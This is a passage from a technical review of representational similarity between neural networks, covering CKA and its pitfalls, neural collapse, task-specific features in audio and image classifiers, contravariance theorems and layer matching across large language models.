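Xie and colleagues suspected that networks trained only to estimate distance learn so much about an object's category because the objects in their training pictures vary. To test this, they trained some networks on pictures of a single category and others on pictures of all 117. Neither group had to name the object, but the middle layers of the networks trained on all 117 categories contained better information about its category.

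Variation in an irrelevant property can also have the opposite effect near the output. In networks that had to name the object, varying its position made the middle layers represent position better but made the last two layers less sensitive to it.

The early-layer result may be less precise than it looks. Xie and colleagues used ordinary linear CKA, which gives scores that are too high when units far outnumber inputs. If they kept every position of every channel and the pictures were 224 pixels square, the usual size for ResNet-18, the 3rd layer would have about 200,000 units for only 2,000 inputs. Inflation on that scale would push both same-task and cross-task scores towards 1, which could hide a small gap between them but couldn't create one.

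ResNet-18's shortcut connections may also help keep its layers alike for longer. A network without them might show the effect of the target sooner.

Changing the training objective seems to have a similar effect to changing the target. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes a comparison of image networks trained with and without labels. Their intermediate layers were very similar, but their final layers diverged, and the networks trained with labels emphasised the differences between classes.

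The pattern reverses when the two networks take different kinds of input. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) measures how often two inputs that are close neighbours in one network are also close neighbours in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two language models, one that generates text and one that produces representations of it, scored around 0.5 across many early and middle layers. An image network given pictures and a language model given the accompanying text were similar mainly in later layers, and their highest score was only 0.143. Early layers that process pixels share few low-level features with early layers that process words. The rule that early layers match best therefore applies to networks that take the same kind of input.

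### Similarity that comes from the architecture

Early layers can look alike across tasks without having learned the same thing. In *A Methodology for Exploring Deep Convolutional Features in Relation to Hand-Crafted Features*, Yanchenko, Soltani and colleagues (2021) trained networks with three convolutional layers on spectrograms of four-second music clips. They used CKA to compare each layer with features that audio engineers calculate by fixed formulas, such as the average power in each frequency band or the time a band takes to fade.

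The early layers of networks trained on single notes were very similar to these hand-made features, but so were the early layers of untrained networks. In the third convolutional layer, the untrained networks were closer to the hand-made features than the trained ones were.

This is probably because a convolutional filter with random weights still adds up values from neighbouring times and frequencies. Its output therefore keeps much of the spectrogram's pattern of loud and quiet regions, which the hand-made features also summarise. Every untrained layer could identify instruments and composers well above chance, and training improved only the later layers.

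Two music networks trained on different tasks could thus have similar early layers because neither has moved far from a common starting point. To show that the similarity is learned, a researcher has to compare it with the similarity between untrained networks. In the CIFAR experiment, networks trained on different image collections resembled one another but did not resemble untrained networks, so much of their early similarity must have come from training.

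The same may be true of the speaker networks, because their first layer takes raw sound. A filter with 32 random weights doesn't pick out a clean frequency band, so the first layer probably has more to learn than it would in a network that receives a spectrogram. Pairing the filters of two untrained speaker networks would show how many good matches arise without training.

Architecture can also make networks differ. Yanchenko and colleagues tested five architectures, including one whose filters covered only time and one whose filters covered only frequency. The time-only network was especially similar to a hand-designed feature that also summarises each frequency over time. If networks with different architectures don't match, the shape of their filters could therefore be the cause.

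A larger change in architecture can reverse the usual pattern. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* describes a CKA comparison of convolutional networks with vision transformers, which can combine information from distant parts of an image in their first layer. The two kinds of network differed in their early layers and became more alike in later ones. Hermann and Lampinen found that architecture mattered much less than the task, but both their designs were convolutional and they compared only upper layers.

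Width affects how similar networks are, even when they share a design. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks were generally more similar to others of the same width than to the widest network in the study. Training settings can also affect similarity. Mehrer and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, can make networks trained on the same task more alike, although it doesn't remove the differences. A fair baseline therefore uses the same design, width and training settings as the cross-task pair.

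The music study also has evidence against a strong effect of the task. Yanchenko and colleagues trained separate networks to identify the instrument, the pitch and the volume of the same notes, and used a linear model to predict all three from each layer. The predictions were almost equally good whichever task the network had trained on. In Hermann and Lampinen's image networks, by contrast, the features that a task didn't need became harder to read out.

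Depth may explain part of this difference. Yanchenko and colleagues tested layers only up to the third convolutional layer, not the fully connected layer above it. In Hermann and Lampinen's AlexNet, irrelevant features were easiest to read out from the last convolutional layer and became harder to read out in the fully connected layers.

The result was also less clear for orchestral recordings. Features from a network trained to identify the orchestra predicted the correct Beethoven symphony 47.4% of the time, compared with 62.0% for a network trained to identify the symphony. The second network could also use its fully connected layers, so not all of the gap is due to the features.

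### Subtracting the same-task drop

A simple way to use a same-task baseline is to subtract it from the cross-task similarity. For example, a researcher could measure similarity in an early and a late layer, for a cross-task pair of networks and a same-task pair of the same design.

| Pair | Early layer | Late layer | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Same-task | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
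| Difference | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Similarity falls by 0.35 even when the task stays the same, which leaves only 0.23 of the 0.58 drop, or 40%, for the task. Without the same-task pair, the researcher might attribute the whole drop to the task.

This figure is only a rough guide, partly because it depends on the scale. If the scores are correlations and the researcher squares them, as Mehrer and colleagues did, the cross-task drop becomes 0.74 and the same-task drop becomes 0.54. The task's share is then 0.20 out of 0.74, or 27%, even though the networks are the same.

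Every cross-task pair also has two same-task baselines, one for each task, and they can differ widely. In Hermann and Lampinen's study, the similarity between networks was 0.62 for shape and 0.41 for texture. The apparent effect of switching from shape to texture is therefore 0.21 larger with the shape baseline than with the texture baseline. Averaging the baselines gives a single number but hides that the random start matters more for one task than for the other.

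Subtraction assumes that the effects of the task and the random start add up. They may not, because the task can determine how much the random start matters. Suppose that half of all networks trained on XOR learn the AND and OR units and half learn the other solution, while networks trained on a second task always learn AND and OR. Two networks with the same solution have a correlation of 1, and two with different solutions have a correlation of −0.79. XOR networks then have an average correlation of about 0.10, both with one another and with networks trained on the second task. The task therefore appears to have no effect if the baseline is the correlation among XOR networks, but an effect of 0.90 if the baseline is the correlation among networks trained on the second task, which is 1.

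A low baseline also limits how much of the task's effect can be seen with measures that can't go below zero, such as CKA. If same-task similarity in a late layer has already fallen to 0.10, changing the task can lower it by at most 0.10, however different the features become.

The subtraction also needs several networks for each task, because one pair may be unusually similar or different. Afonja and colleagues paired the filters of only one network from each dataset, so they had no same-task score to subtract. The random start could account for much or hardly any of the trouble they had in layers 4 and 5.

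## The argument from task specificity, premise by premise

Afonja and colleagues explain the trouble in layers 4 and 5 by what those layers are for. Deep layers serve the speakers a network has to identify, and their two networks had to identify different speakers. Applied to classifiers in general, this explanation is an argument with four premises:

1. Units in early layers respond to short stretches of input, which are much alike from task to task. Few kinds of filter are useful there, such as filters for frequency bands.
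2. The last hidden layer must let the output layer, which only takes weighted sums, separate the task's classes.
3. Training weakens distinctions that the labels don't need.
4. Different tasks keep different distinctions, so their later layers diverge.

Most of these can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and the kind of mismatch we should expect depends on the degree.

### Few useful filters for short inputs

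Afonja and colleagues compare their first-layer filters to the Fourier transform, a standard calculation that splits a sound into its frequencies. They call the transform a "jack-of-all-trades representation" because many audio tasks can use it. That would explain why networks trained on speech, music and street noise all learn frequency bands.

These filters can be useful without being necessary. A first-layer filter in the speaker networks covers 32 samples, so at each position all of the layer's filters (at least 128) compute weighted sums of the same 32 numbers. If 32 of the filters are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, their outputs determine all 32 samples and therefore the output of any other filter at that position. Before the non-linear function, any two layers that meet this condition have a perfect linear match, even if one has clean frequency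 bands and the other has random weights.

A high linear match in the first layer is therefore weak evidence that only a few kinds of filter are useful. The match may show only that a wide layer loses very little of a short input. Later units cover many more samples and come after several non-linear steps, so nothing guarantees a linear match there. The studies that found band-pass filters in networks trained on different kinds of sound are better evidence for the premise, because they looked at the filters themselves.

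However, Lee and colleagues' music and speech networks had different numbers of low-frequency filters, and Ravanelli and Bengio's standard network did well with messy filters. So the premise seems right about the general kind of filter that early layers learn, but it doesn't settle how many filters cover each frequency band or how clean they are.

### What the output layer requires

For each class c, the output layer computes a score

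score(c) = **w**(c)·**h** + b(c)

where **h** is the last hidden layer's response to the input, and **w**(c) and b(c) are the weights and bias for that class. The network chooses the class with the highest score. If it classifies its training examples correctly, weighted sums of the last hidden layer must be enough to tell the classes apart.

This premise is true by design, so the only real objection is that it requires so little. The two XOR networks met the requirement with very different hidden layers. When a layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, weighted sums of those units can usually produce any labelling of the examples, so the requirement hardly restricts the layer. It restricts the speaker networks more, because their last hidden layer has 128 units, far fewer than the roughly 83,000 clips used to train the LibriSpeech network.

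The premise also needs rewording for networks that don't classify. If a network estimates the distance to an object, a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer has to give that distance. A network trained without labels, such as BYOL-A, has no classes to separate, so the argument doesn't directly apply to it.

### Neural collapse

Classifiers often develop a last hidden layer that is much more regular than the output layer needs. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, called this neural collapse. It happens when training continues after the network classifies essentially every training example correctly. The training loss can still fall at that point because it also depends on how far the right class's score is above the others.

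During this terminal phase, four changes happen together:

- Responses to examples of the same class move towards the class average, until the variation within each class is negligible.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
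- The network comes to choose whichever class has the nearest average.

For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages approaches −1/(C − 1). Two classes end up on opposite sides of the centre, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron. With 1,251 classes, as in the speaker networks, the angle would be just over 90 degrees.

Papyan and colleagues found this pattern in three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) trained on seven image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used equal numbers of examples per class and trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data. Because some collections contain mislabelled images, they dated the terminal phase from the pass when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that the features of collapse appear before the terminal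 phase and strengthen gradually during it.

Under full collapse, all examples of the same class would have the same response in the last hidden layer, and the responses to any two examples of different classes would be equally far apart. The distances between responses would then depend only on the labels, so the last hidden layers of networks trained on the same examples and labels would have a CKA of 1 on those examples, whatever the networks' initial weights.

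Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images. This may explain the apparent conflict with the ten CIFAR-10 networks of Mehrer and colleagues, whose last layers shared only 44% of the variance in distances between test images.

### Training examples and new examples

The difference matters a great deal. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured collapse separately on training and test images, using the ratio

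(average squared distance of responses from their class average) / (average squared distance of class averages from the overall average)

A ratio near zero means the classes have collapsed. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the classes collapsed on the training images but not on the test images.

Hui and colleagues also argue that complete collapse on new images is unrealistic. Their definition requires it for training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten images would have to send every new image to the right class's point. In their experiments, larger training sets gave more collapse on test images but less on training images.

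This may be why Mehrer and colleagues' networks agreed so poorly on individual test images. If the networks had reached the terminal phase, they might look much more alike on training images. Two researchers could therefore compare the same last layers and reach opposite conclusions if one probed them with training images and the other with test images.

Researchers disagree about how general collapse is. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, cite work by Galanti and colleagues that found collapse on test images and even on new classes. Hui and colleagues reply that this work doesn't meet their definition, which holds the number of training examples fixed while training continues. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* states that inspection of deep networks and the visual cortex does not support neural collapse, though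 it makes this point in passing and cites other studies for it. The disagreement may partly be about which inputs to examine.

Even on training images, Hui and colleagues found exceptions. Variation within classes did not become negligible in VGG networks trained on two of the collections, although Papyan and colleagues had included that architecture and both collections in their study. Hui and colleagues also note that a network trained for less than one pass through its data won't collapse, because it never fits its training set. Many models trained on huge collections of internet text are trained this way. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists network size relative to the data, the training loss and the course of optimisation among the conditions that later work has studied.

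Linear separation is enough for the second premise of the argument from task specificity, so the argument doesn't need full collapse. Where collapse occurs, it makes the prediction much sharper, because it shows that the labels shape the whole arrangement of responses. Hui and colleagues found settings where more collapse made the last layer's features less useful for another task, as we would expect if collapse weakens distinctions that the other task needs.

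### Speaker information in a word recogniser

Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2020) provide the most direct audio evidence that training weakens distinctions the task does not need, in *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*. They trained two networks with the same convolutional design, one to identify which of 793 words was at the middle of a two-second clip and the other to identify which of 433 people was speaking. The clips came from newspaper readings and spoken Wikipedia articles, with background noise added. The word network got 22.7% of test clips wrong and the speaker network 1%.

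For each layer, the researchers estimated how easily weighted sums could separate 50 words, each spoken by 50 people, and 50 speakers, each saying 50 words. Their measure, manifold capacity, is the largest number of classes (words or speakers) per feature at which a weighted sum can still separate the two groups in about half of all random divisions of the classes. A higher capacity means the classes are easier to separate.

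In the word network, words became easier to separate with depth and speakers became harder to separate. By the end, speakers were harder to separate than in an untrained network of the same design. In the speaker network, speakers became easier to separate in later layers, while words became harder to separate and ended up less separable than they were with random weights.

The comparison with untrained networks matters because information can become harder to read out with depth even without training. Hermann and Lampinen showed this using pictures of large letters made of small copies of another letter. A linear classifier identified either letter more than 60% of the time from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Accuracy then fell through the fully connected layers. A decline with depth alone therefore doesn't show that training discards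 information. Stephenson and colleagues' word network provides stronger evidence, because training reduced its speaker information below the untrained level.

A network trained on both tasks at once separated both words and speakers, though neither as well as a network trained on that task alone. So the architecture can represent both kinds of information, and what it keeps depends on the training labels. The weaker results suggest that the two distinctions compete for the network's capacity.

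When capacity is low, weighted sums have trouble extracting the information, but a more complicated calculation might still succeed. Stephenson and colleagues also found that each speaker class spread over more directions, which made it harder to separate from the others. The classes did not get larger relative to the distance of their centres from the overall average.

The loss of irrelevant information doesn't always begin at the same depth. In the word network, speaker separability fell fairly evenly across the layers. The researchers also studied Deep Speech 2, which trains on LibriSpeech to transcribe speech letter by letter. It has two convolutional layers followed by five recurrent layers, which carry information through time. Speaker separability stayed level or rose slightly in the convolutional layers and dropped only in the last half of the network. The argument implies that there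 is less irrelevant information at the end than at the beginning, but not where the drop starts.

### Tempo in a music tagger

Tempo is a similar case. In *Transfer learning for music classification and regression tasks*, Choi, Fazekas and colleagues (2017) trained a five-layer convolutional network to label music clips with 50 tags, such as genre, mood, era and instruments. None of the tags was directly about tempo. They then used the network's features to recognise 13 kinds of ballroom dance, which differ mainly in rhythm and tempo.

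Choi and colleagues tested features from 28 combinations of layers. The first three layers together gave the best accuracy, 86.7%, and the first layer alone reached 73.8%. None of the seven worst combinations included the first layer. The researchers conjecture that the deep layers are mostly insensitive to tempo.

However, the main cause may be the architecture rather than the labels. After each convolutional layer, this network keeps only the largest response in each small region of time and frequency. By the fifth layer, each channel has one number for a 29-second clip. The architecture would therefore discard much of the timing even if the tags included tempo. Training the same architecture with tempo labels would show how much timing information the later layers could keep.

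### Irrelevant distinctions that survive

Training usually weakens irrelevant distinctions without removing them. The networks in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) had to report the direction of a target and ignore the flankers, which were distracting objects with their own directions. Deeper layers suppressed the irrelevant features more, but never completely. When the flankers' direction differed from the target's and a network made a mistake, it nearly always reported the flankers' direction. So even weak leftover information can affect a network's output.

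How much irrelevant information a network keeps also depends on when training stops. *Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy* measured mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. It found a compression phase, in which this information decreases, but the phase was more pronounced on the training set. Common early-stopping rules usually ended training before compression began or just as it was starting. Two networks with the same labels could therefore keep different amounts of irrelevant information because one trained for longer.

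Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained an 18-layer ResNet on the five new labels. The activations in the last hidden layer collapsed into five clusters, as we would expect from Papyan and colleagues' results. But each cluster contained two smaller ones, one for each original class.

To measure how much had survived, Yang and colleagues split each of the five clusters in two automatically, without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's responses, using the ten resulting groups as labels. The classifier identified the original classes of test images with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network of the same design trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

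Splitting classes produced a similar result. The researchers randomly divided each CIFAR-10 class in two, giving 20 labels. Early in training, the responses formed ten clusters, one for each original class, and traces of these remained at the end. In both experiments, the inputs shaped the last hidden layer before the labels did.

This shows that a collapsed layer can retain distinctions that are absent from the labels. It is weaker evidence about distinctions that aren't needed for the task at all. Airplanes and dogs look so different that the network probably has to detect them separately before giving them the same label, but a word recogniser doesn't have to identify the speaker before recognising a word.

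Another experiment by Yang and colleagues fits this reading. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 with its 20 official groups of similar classes as the labels. Bicycles and motorcycles became mixed, as did crabs and lobsters, while buses and trains stayed apart from the bicycles. When the researchers grouped the classes at random, the original classes were much better separated. The network seems to merge two classes most completely when the same features identify both.

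Yang and colleagues found the effect in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and some training settings made it stronger than others. How much irrelevant information a layer keeps therefore depends on the architecture and training settings as well as on the labels.

Training can also weaken distinctions that would help with the task. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on pictures where shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied on colour, and in some layers of AlexNet shape was harder to decode than before training. Since either feature was enough to predict the labels, the labels alone can't explain why the networks favoured colour.

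### Two speakers and two words

A small example shows how these premises lead to a mismatch. Two speakers each record the same two words, which gives four recordings. The last hidden layer of a speaker network has one unit, s, which is 1 for the first speaker and −1 for the second. The last hidden layer of a word network also has one unit, w, which is 1 for the first word and −1 for the second.

| Recording | Speaker network (s) | Word network (w) |
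|---|---|---|
| Speaker 1, word 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Speaker 1, word 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Speaker 2, word 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Speaker 2, word 2 | −1 | −1 |

Both networks classify perfectly. The products of s and w are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which add up to 0, so CKA is 0. The linear match is also 0, because no multiple of s helps predict w.

Now suppose that each network keeps the other distinction in a second unit, with a fraction t of the main unit's variance. The speaker network's units are s and √t·w, and the word network's are √t·s and w. The table XᵀY then has two non-zero entries, both equal to 4√t, so its squared size is 32t. The sizes of XᵀX and YᵀY are both 4√(1 + t²). This gives

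CKA = 32t / ( 16(1 + t²) ) = 2t / (1 + t²)

Without noise, the linear match is perfect for every t above 0, because multiplying the weak unit by 1/√t restores the distinction.

Real responses also vary for other reasons, such as background noise in the recordings. If this unrelated variation has variance e in the weak unit, the best weighted sum explains a share t/(t + e) of the variance in the other network's main distinction. The last column of the table uses e = 0.1.

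| t | CKA without noise | Linear match without noise | Share of the weak distinction recoverable with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CKA falls steeply while much of the information is still recoverable. At t = 0.1, CKA is low enough to suggest that the layers have little in common, although a weighted sum can recover half the variance of the missing distinction even with noise. When t is much smaller than the noise, the linear match fails too.

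In the example, a network weakens a distinction by shrinking one unit's response. Stephenson and colleagues' measurements suggest a messier process, in which the responses to each speaker spread over more directions. Recovering the speaker would then take more than amplifying one unit's response, and a linear match could fail sooner.

### Tasks whose labels overlap

Speaker and word are independent in the four recordings, which makes the mismatch as large as possible. Most pairs of tasks overlap more. Suppose one network trains on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and another on Yang and colleagues' five merged classes, and both collapse completely. If the classes within each task are equal in size, the collapsed layer varies equally in nine directions in the ten-class network and in four directions in the five-class network. All four are among the nine, because the ten-class network must also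 make every distinction that the five-class network makes. CKA is the number of shared directions divided by the square root of 9 × 4, or 4/6 = 0.67.

The probe inputs can also create overlap. Suppose that in eight recordings the first speaker says word 1 three times and word 2 once, and the second says word 1 once and word 2 three times. The correlation between s and w is then 0.5, and CKA between the one-unit layers rises from 0 to 0.25, although neither network has changed.

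The overlap between the two speaker networks' tasks is harder to judge. The tasks have no speakers in common, but both require telling voices apart, and a feature such as a voice's typical pitch could help with either group of speakers. If the argument is right, these two networks should therefore differ less from each other than a speaker network differs from a word network.

Afonja and colleagues offer some evidence for their conclusion that at least some of the learned features are specific to the speakers in the training data. They trained copies of the LibriSpeech network on two subsets of its data, each with 19,160 clips. A copy trained on clips from nearly all the speakers reached 80.06% accuracy, but one trained on clips from only 200 of them reached 37.58%.

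However, the second copy also had little chance to learn the output weights for the other 1,051 speakers, so its accuracy could have been low even if its hidden layers were just as good. Since 200 speakers are only 16% of the total, the copy probably recognised many people whose recordings it had never received. It could do this because the target network's answers gave scores for every speaker. That would be difficult if the copy's later features worked only for the 200 speakers it had heard.

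### Which mismatches the argument predicts

The argument best supports the prediction of a geometric mismatch. If two tasks require different distinctions and training weakens those each task doesn't require, CKA between the two networks' last hidden layers should be low. It should be higher when the labels overlap or when training stops early. Similarity should fall through the intermediate layers as each network strengthens the distinctions its task requires, but the premises don't determine at which layer this begins. Hui and colleagues report only preliminary evidence that some form of collapse also occurs in earlier layers.

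A linear mismatch arises only if training removes the unneeded distinctions, reduces them below the noise, or tangles them so that weighted sums can't extract them. Stitching fails only under the same conditions. If a word network keeps the speaker distinction weakly but cleanly, the connecting layer can amplify it for the later part of a speaker network.

Weakening alone doesn't predict a unit mismatch either. In the example with two units per network, each unit has a perfectly correlated partner in the other network for any t above 0. Units mismatch only when one network lacks a feature or spreads it over its units differently.

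The argument also doesn't explain why networks trained on the same task diverge. They have the same labels and need to make the same distinctions, so the premises give no reason for their later layers to differ. With full collapse, those layers would have the same geometry on the training examples. The differences that Mehrer and colleagues measured must come from something the labels don't determine. The four premises omit task difficulty, which can affect how closely later layers match, and they don't imply that networks with the same outputs have the same representation.

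The argument also doesn't easily explain the results of the original filter experiment. Afonja and colleagues' comparison ignored how strongly filters responded, so a filter could still match its counterpart in the other network even if it responded ten times more weakly. Weaker responses alone therefore can't account for the missing pairs in layers 4 and 5.

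## When later layers do match across networks

In some networks, the later layers match about as well as the early ones. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) found this in language models from five organisations. In theory, networks that solve the same hard problem are likely to have matching layers, because the problem may have few solutions.

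### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle in 2024, and Yamins and Aran Nayebi turned it into theorems two years later in *Contravariance Theory*. The principle is that fewer networks of a fixed size can solve a hard task than an easy one. Two networks that both solve a hard task are therefore more likely to be alike.

XOR is an easy task, with only four inputs and at least two quite different solutions. A network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object has to classify a huge variety of photographs correctly, which should rule out most alternative solutions.

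Task specificity alone doesn't explain why networks trained on the same task should match in detail. If the task is hard enough, a network of limited size may have few ways to separate the classes in its hidden layers, which could explain the match.

The evidence that harder tasks make networks more alike is mixed. *Contravariance Theory* cites Huang and colleagues (2025), who trained recurrent networks from different initial weights. On harder tasks, the networks' activity became more similar, even though their weights became more different. But Hermann and Lampinen's networks were less alike when they had to use an XOR feature than when they could use an easy one. "Hard" therefore can't simply mean hard to learn. Yamins and Nayebi define difficulty as the number of units a task forces a layer to use.

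### From a linear match to a unit match

Yamins and Nayebi compare networks on the sum each unit computes before its ReLU. Their first theorem is that if two networks have a perfect linear match at two neighbouring layers, then every unit the task uses in the earlier layer has a perfect unit match in the other network.

The task uses a unit if the unit's sum is negative for some inputs and positive for others, and the next layer gives its output a non-zero weight. A unit whose sum is always positive doesn't count as used, because its ReLU never changes the sum.

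The proof relies on the bend in the ReLU, where the response stops being flat and starts to rise. A linear map can stretch and mix responses, but it can't move a bend to different inputs. Suppose the sums in one network are the two independent units u₁ and u₂ from the earlier example, and the sums in the other are the same two units rotated by 45 degrees. Before the ReLU, the linear match is perfect. If the sums follow a normal distribution, the match drops to 0.70 after the ReLU, because the rotated units bend at different inputs. For the match to carry over to the next layer, the used units have to correspond one to one.

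The theorem also gives a minimum for the fraction of units that match. If a layer has d units, and m is the smallest number of them that a network of this design could use and still do the task equally well, then at least m/d of the units match. In a layer of 128 units, at least 75% are guaranteed to match if the task needs 96 units, but only about 8% are guaranteed to match if it needs 10.

### A match that spreads backwards

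The second theorem assumes a linear match only at the last layer. If the networks are minimal, which roughly means that no layer has redundant units, the earlier layers also have a unit match. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. Informally, if the networks differed at an earlier layer, the non-linear steps above it would amplify the difference until the last layers no longer matched.

In exceptional cases, different earlier layers happen to produce the same result. Yamins and Nayebi prove that these cases take up zero volume in the space of possible weights, so weights drawn at random would almost never produce one. Training doesn't draw weights at random, though. Yamins and Nayebi see no obvious reason why it would favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open. They also credit ChatGPT with key steps in the zippering proofs, and say they verified all the final proofs themselves.

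Real networks never match perfectly, so the theorem has an approximate version:

share of units that match ≥ 1 − e² · (L₁ · L₂ · …)² / ( (1 − θ)² · d )

Here e is the mismatch at the last layer, which must be small, and θ is how accurate a unit match has to be to count, with 1 meaning perfect. Each step back has its own L, which limits how much the mismatch can grow in that step.

Suppose each layer has 128 units, e is 0.1, θ is 0.9 and every L is 2. The formula guarantees a match for 97% of units one layer back, 88% two layers back, 50% three layers back and none four layers back. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate these constants for any real network, so we don't know how many layers back the guarantee holds in practice.

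The guarantee is strongest near the output and gets weaker towards the input. But Mehrer and colleagues found that in networks trained on the same task, the first layers were the most alike. Zippering is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that early layers match. A better explanation is that only a few kinds of filters are useful for short inputs.

### Whether real networks meet the conditions

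Most networks have far more weights than their training examples can determine, but Yamins and Nayebi argue that they can still be minimal, because minimality depends on the number of units in a layer, not the total number of weights. A common type of vision transformer has 3,072 units in each non-linear layer, which isn't many for the variety of things in photographs. They also point out that larger language models keep getting better, which suggests that the extra units are useful.

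This is a plausible guess, but they have not measured m for a real network. Measuring it would mean narrowing a layer or removing units, retraining, and finding where performance drops. The improvement with size is also ambiguous, because a wider network may simply be easier to train, even if a narrower one could in principle do as well.

One finding suggests that real networks meet the conditions only partly. *Contravariance Theory* describes work by Thobani and colleagues (2025) on image networks similar to AlexNet, trained from different initial weights. Before each ReLU, the networks came close to a linear match. The match was much worse after the ReLU, then recovered at the next layer's sums. Yamins and Nayebi take this as evidence that the networks use the units for the task. But if nearly every unit had a partner that responded in the same direction, the match would have stayed close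 after the ReLU. Many units therefore probably had no such partner. The near-zero scores that Wang and colleagues found in deep networks also suggest this.

The theorems don't guarantee a high CKA or RSA score either. Suppose one network has two independent units and another has nine copies of the first and one of the second. Each unit has a perfect match in the other network, and the linear match is also perfect, but CKA is only 0.78 because the copies give the first unit's feature more weight.

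Each block of a transformer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi find that a linear match can spread back through the residual stream, but that a unit match is guaranteed only inside the blocks. Failing to find matching units in the residual stream is therefore not evidence against the theory.

These results don't predict that networks with different tasks will match. Zippering requires the last layers to match first, but in Afonja and colleagues' speaker networks, each network's last layer scores a different set of people. The theorems are compatible with matching filters in layers 4 and 5 of those networks, and also with the trouble Afonja and colleagues had finding them.

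### Language models that match at every depth

Wolfram and Schein compared 24 language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They gave each model 2,048 texts, mostly internet news articles, and recorded every layer's response at the end of each text. For each layer and each text, they found the ten other texts that produced the most similar responses. The score for two layers is the share of these ten neighbours they have in common, averaged over all the texts. Unrelated layers would score about 10/2,047, or 0.5%.

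One of the texts was about an ice-climbing course. Seven of its ten neighbours were the same in layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Many of these seven had little to do with climbing, but ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Six neighbours were the same in layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model, while layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model had none in common. So the neighbours changed with depth, but in a similar way in both models.

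In every pair of models, the best match for a layer was usually at about the same relative depth in the other model. For example, a layer 30% of the way through one usually matched a layer about 30% of the way through the other. Layers at corresponding depths were significantly more similar than other pairs of layers, even after Wolfram and Schein allowed for the resemblance between neighbouring layers.

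They also plotted how similar each layer was to its best match in another model, and found that this similarity changed little with depth. By contrast, John Wu, Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues had reported in 2020 that the early layers of older language models were more alike than the later ones.

These results mostly fit the argument from task specificity, although they look like a counterexample. The models have different training data, so strictly speaking, they are cross-task pairs. But they all learn to predict how a text continues, which requires many of the same distinctions right up to the output. If later layers depend on the task, they should match when tasks overlap this much.

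Wolfram and Schein also compared Gemma-2-9B with a version that Google had trained further to follow instructions. On internet text, the two matched strongly at every depth. On instruction prompts, the later layers were much less similar. The extra training had changed the task, but its effect on the later layers appeared only with inputs related to that change. Since the two networks were the same in both comparisons, the difference in results shows how much the probe inputs matter.

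### Audio networks that line up with the brain

In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar order in audio networks with more varied tasks. They used nine public models, built for tasks such as transcribing speech, separating voices and describing sounds in words. They also trained two designs of their own to recognise words, speakers, background sounds or musical genres. An extra version of each design learned the first three tasks together. The word, speaker and background-sound networks were trained on the same recordings with different labels.

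The researchers compared the networks with brain scans of 28 people who listened to 165 short natural sounds. For each stage of a network, they fitted weighted sums of its activations to predict the response at each point in the auditory cortex. In most networks, middle stages best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex, and deeper stages best predicted responses in the surrounding areas, which process sound later. They found the same results with RSA.

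Some state-of-the-art models predicted the brain responses much less well, so this order isn't universal. The task also affected how well networks predicted responses related to speech, music and pitch, and networks trained on several tasks gave the best predictions overall.

Tuckute and colleagues compared each network with the brain, so the shared order doesn't show that the later layers of these networks match one another. Suppose a brain area's response is the sum of two independent features of equal variance, one about words and one about voices. If the last layer of a word network has only the word feature and the last layer of a speaker network has only the voice feature, each layer explains half of the brain area's variance, but the linear match between the two layers is zero.

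This may be close to the real situation. In Stephenson and colleagues' word and speaker networks, which had very similar labels, each network's later layers made the other's classes harder to separate. Two networks can go from simple to complex in the same order and still end up with different features.

### The claim that large models converge

Huh and colleagues made a much stronger claim in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a single model of the world, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. If so, the later layers of large networks should match even if the networks were trained on different tasks.

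The paper's main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. It gave the pictures to image networks and the captions to language models, then measured how many of each picture-caption pair's ten nearest neighbours the two had in common. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the image networks.

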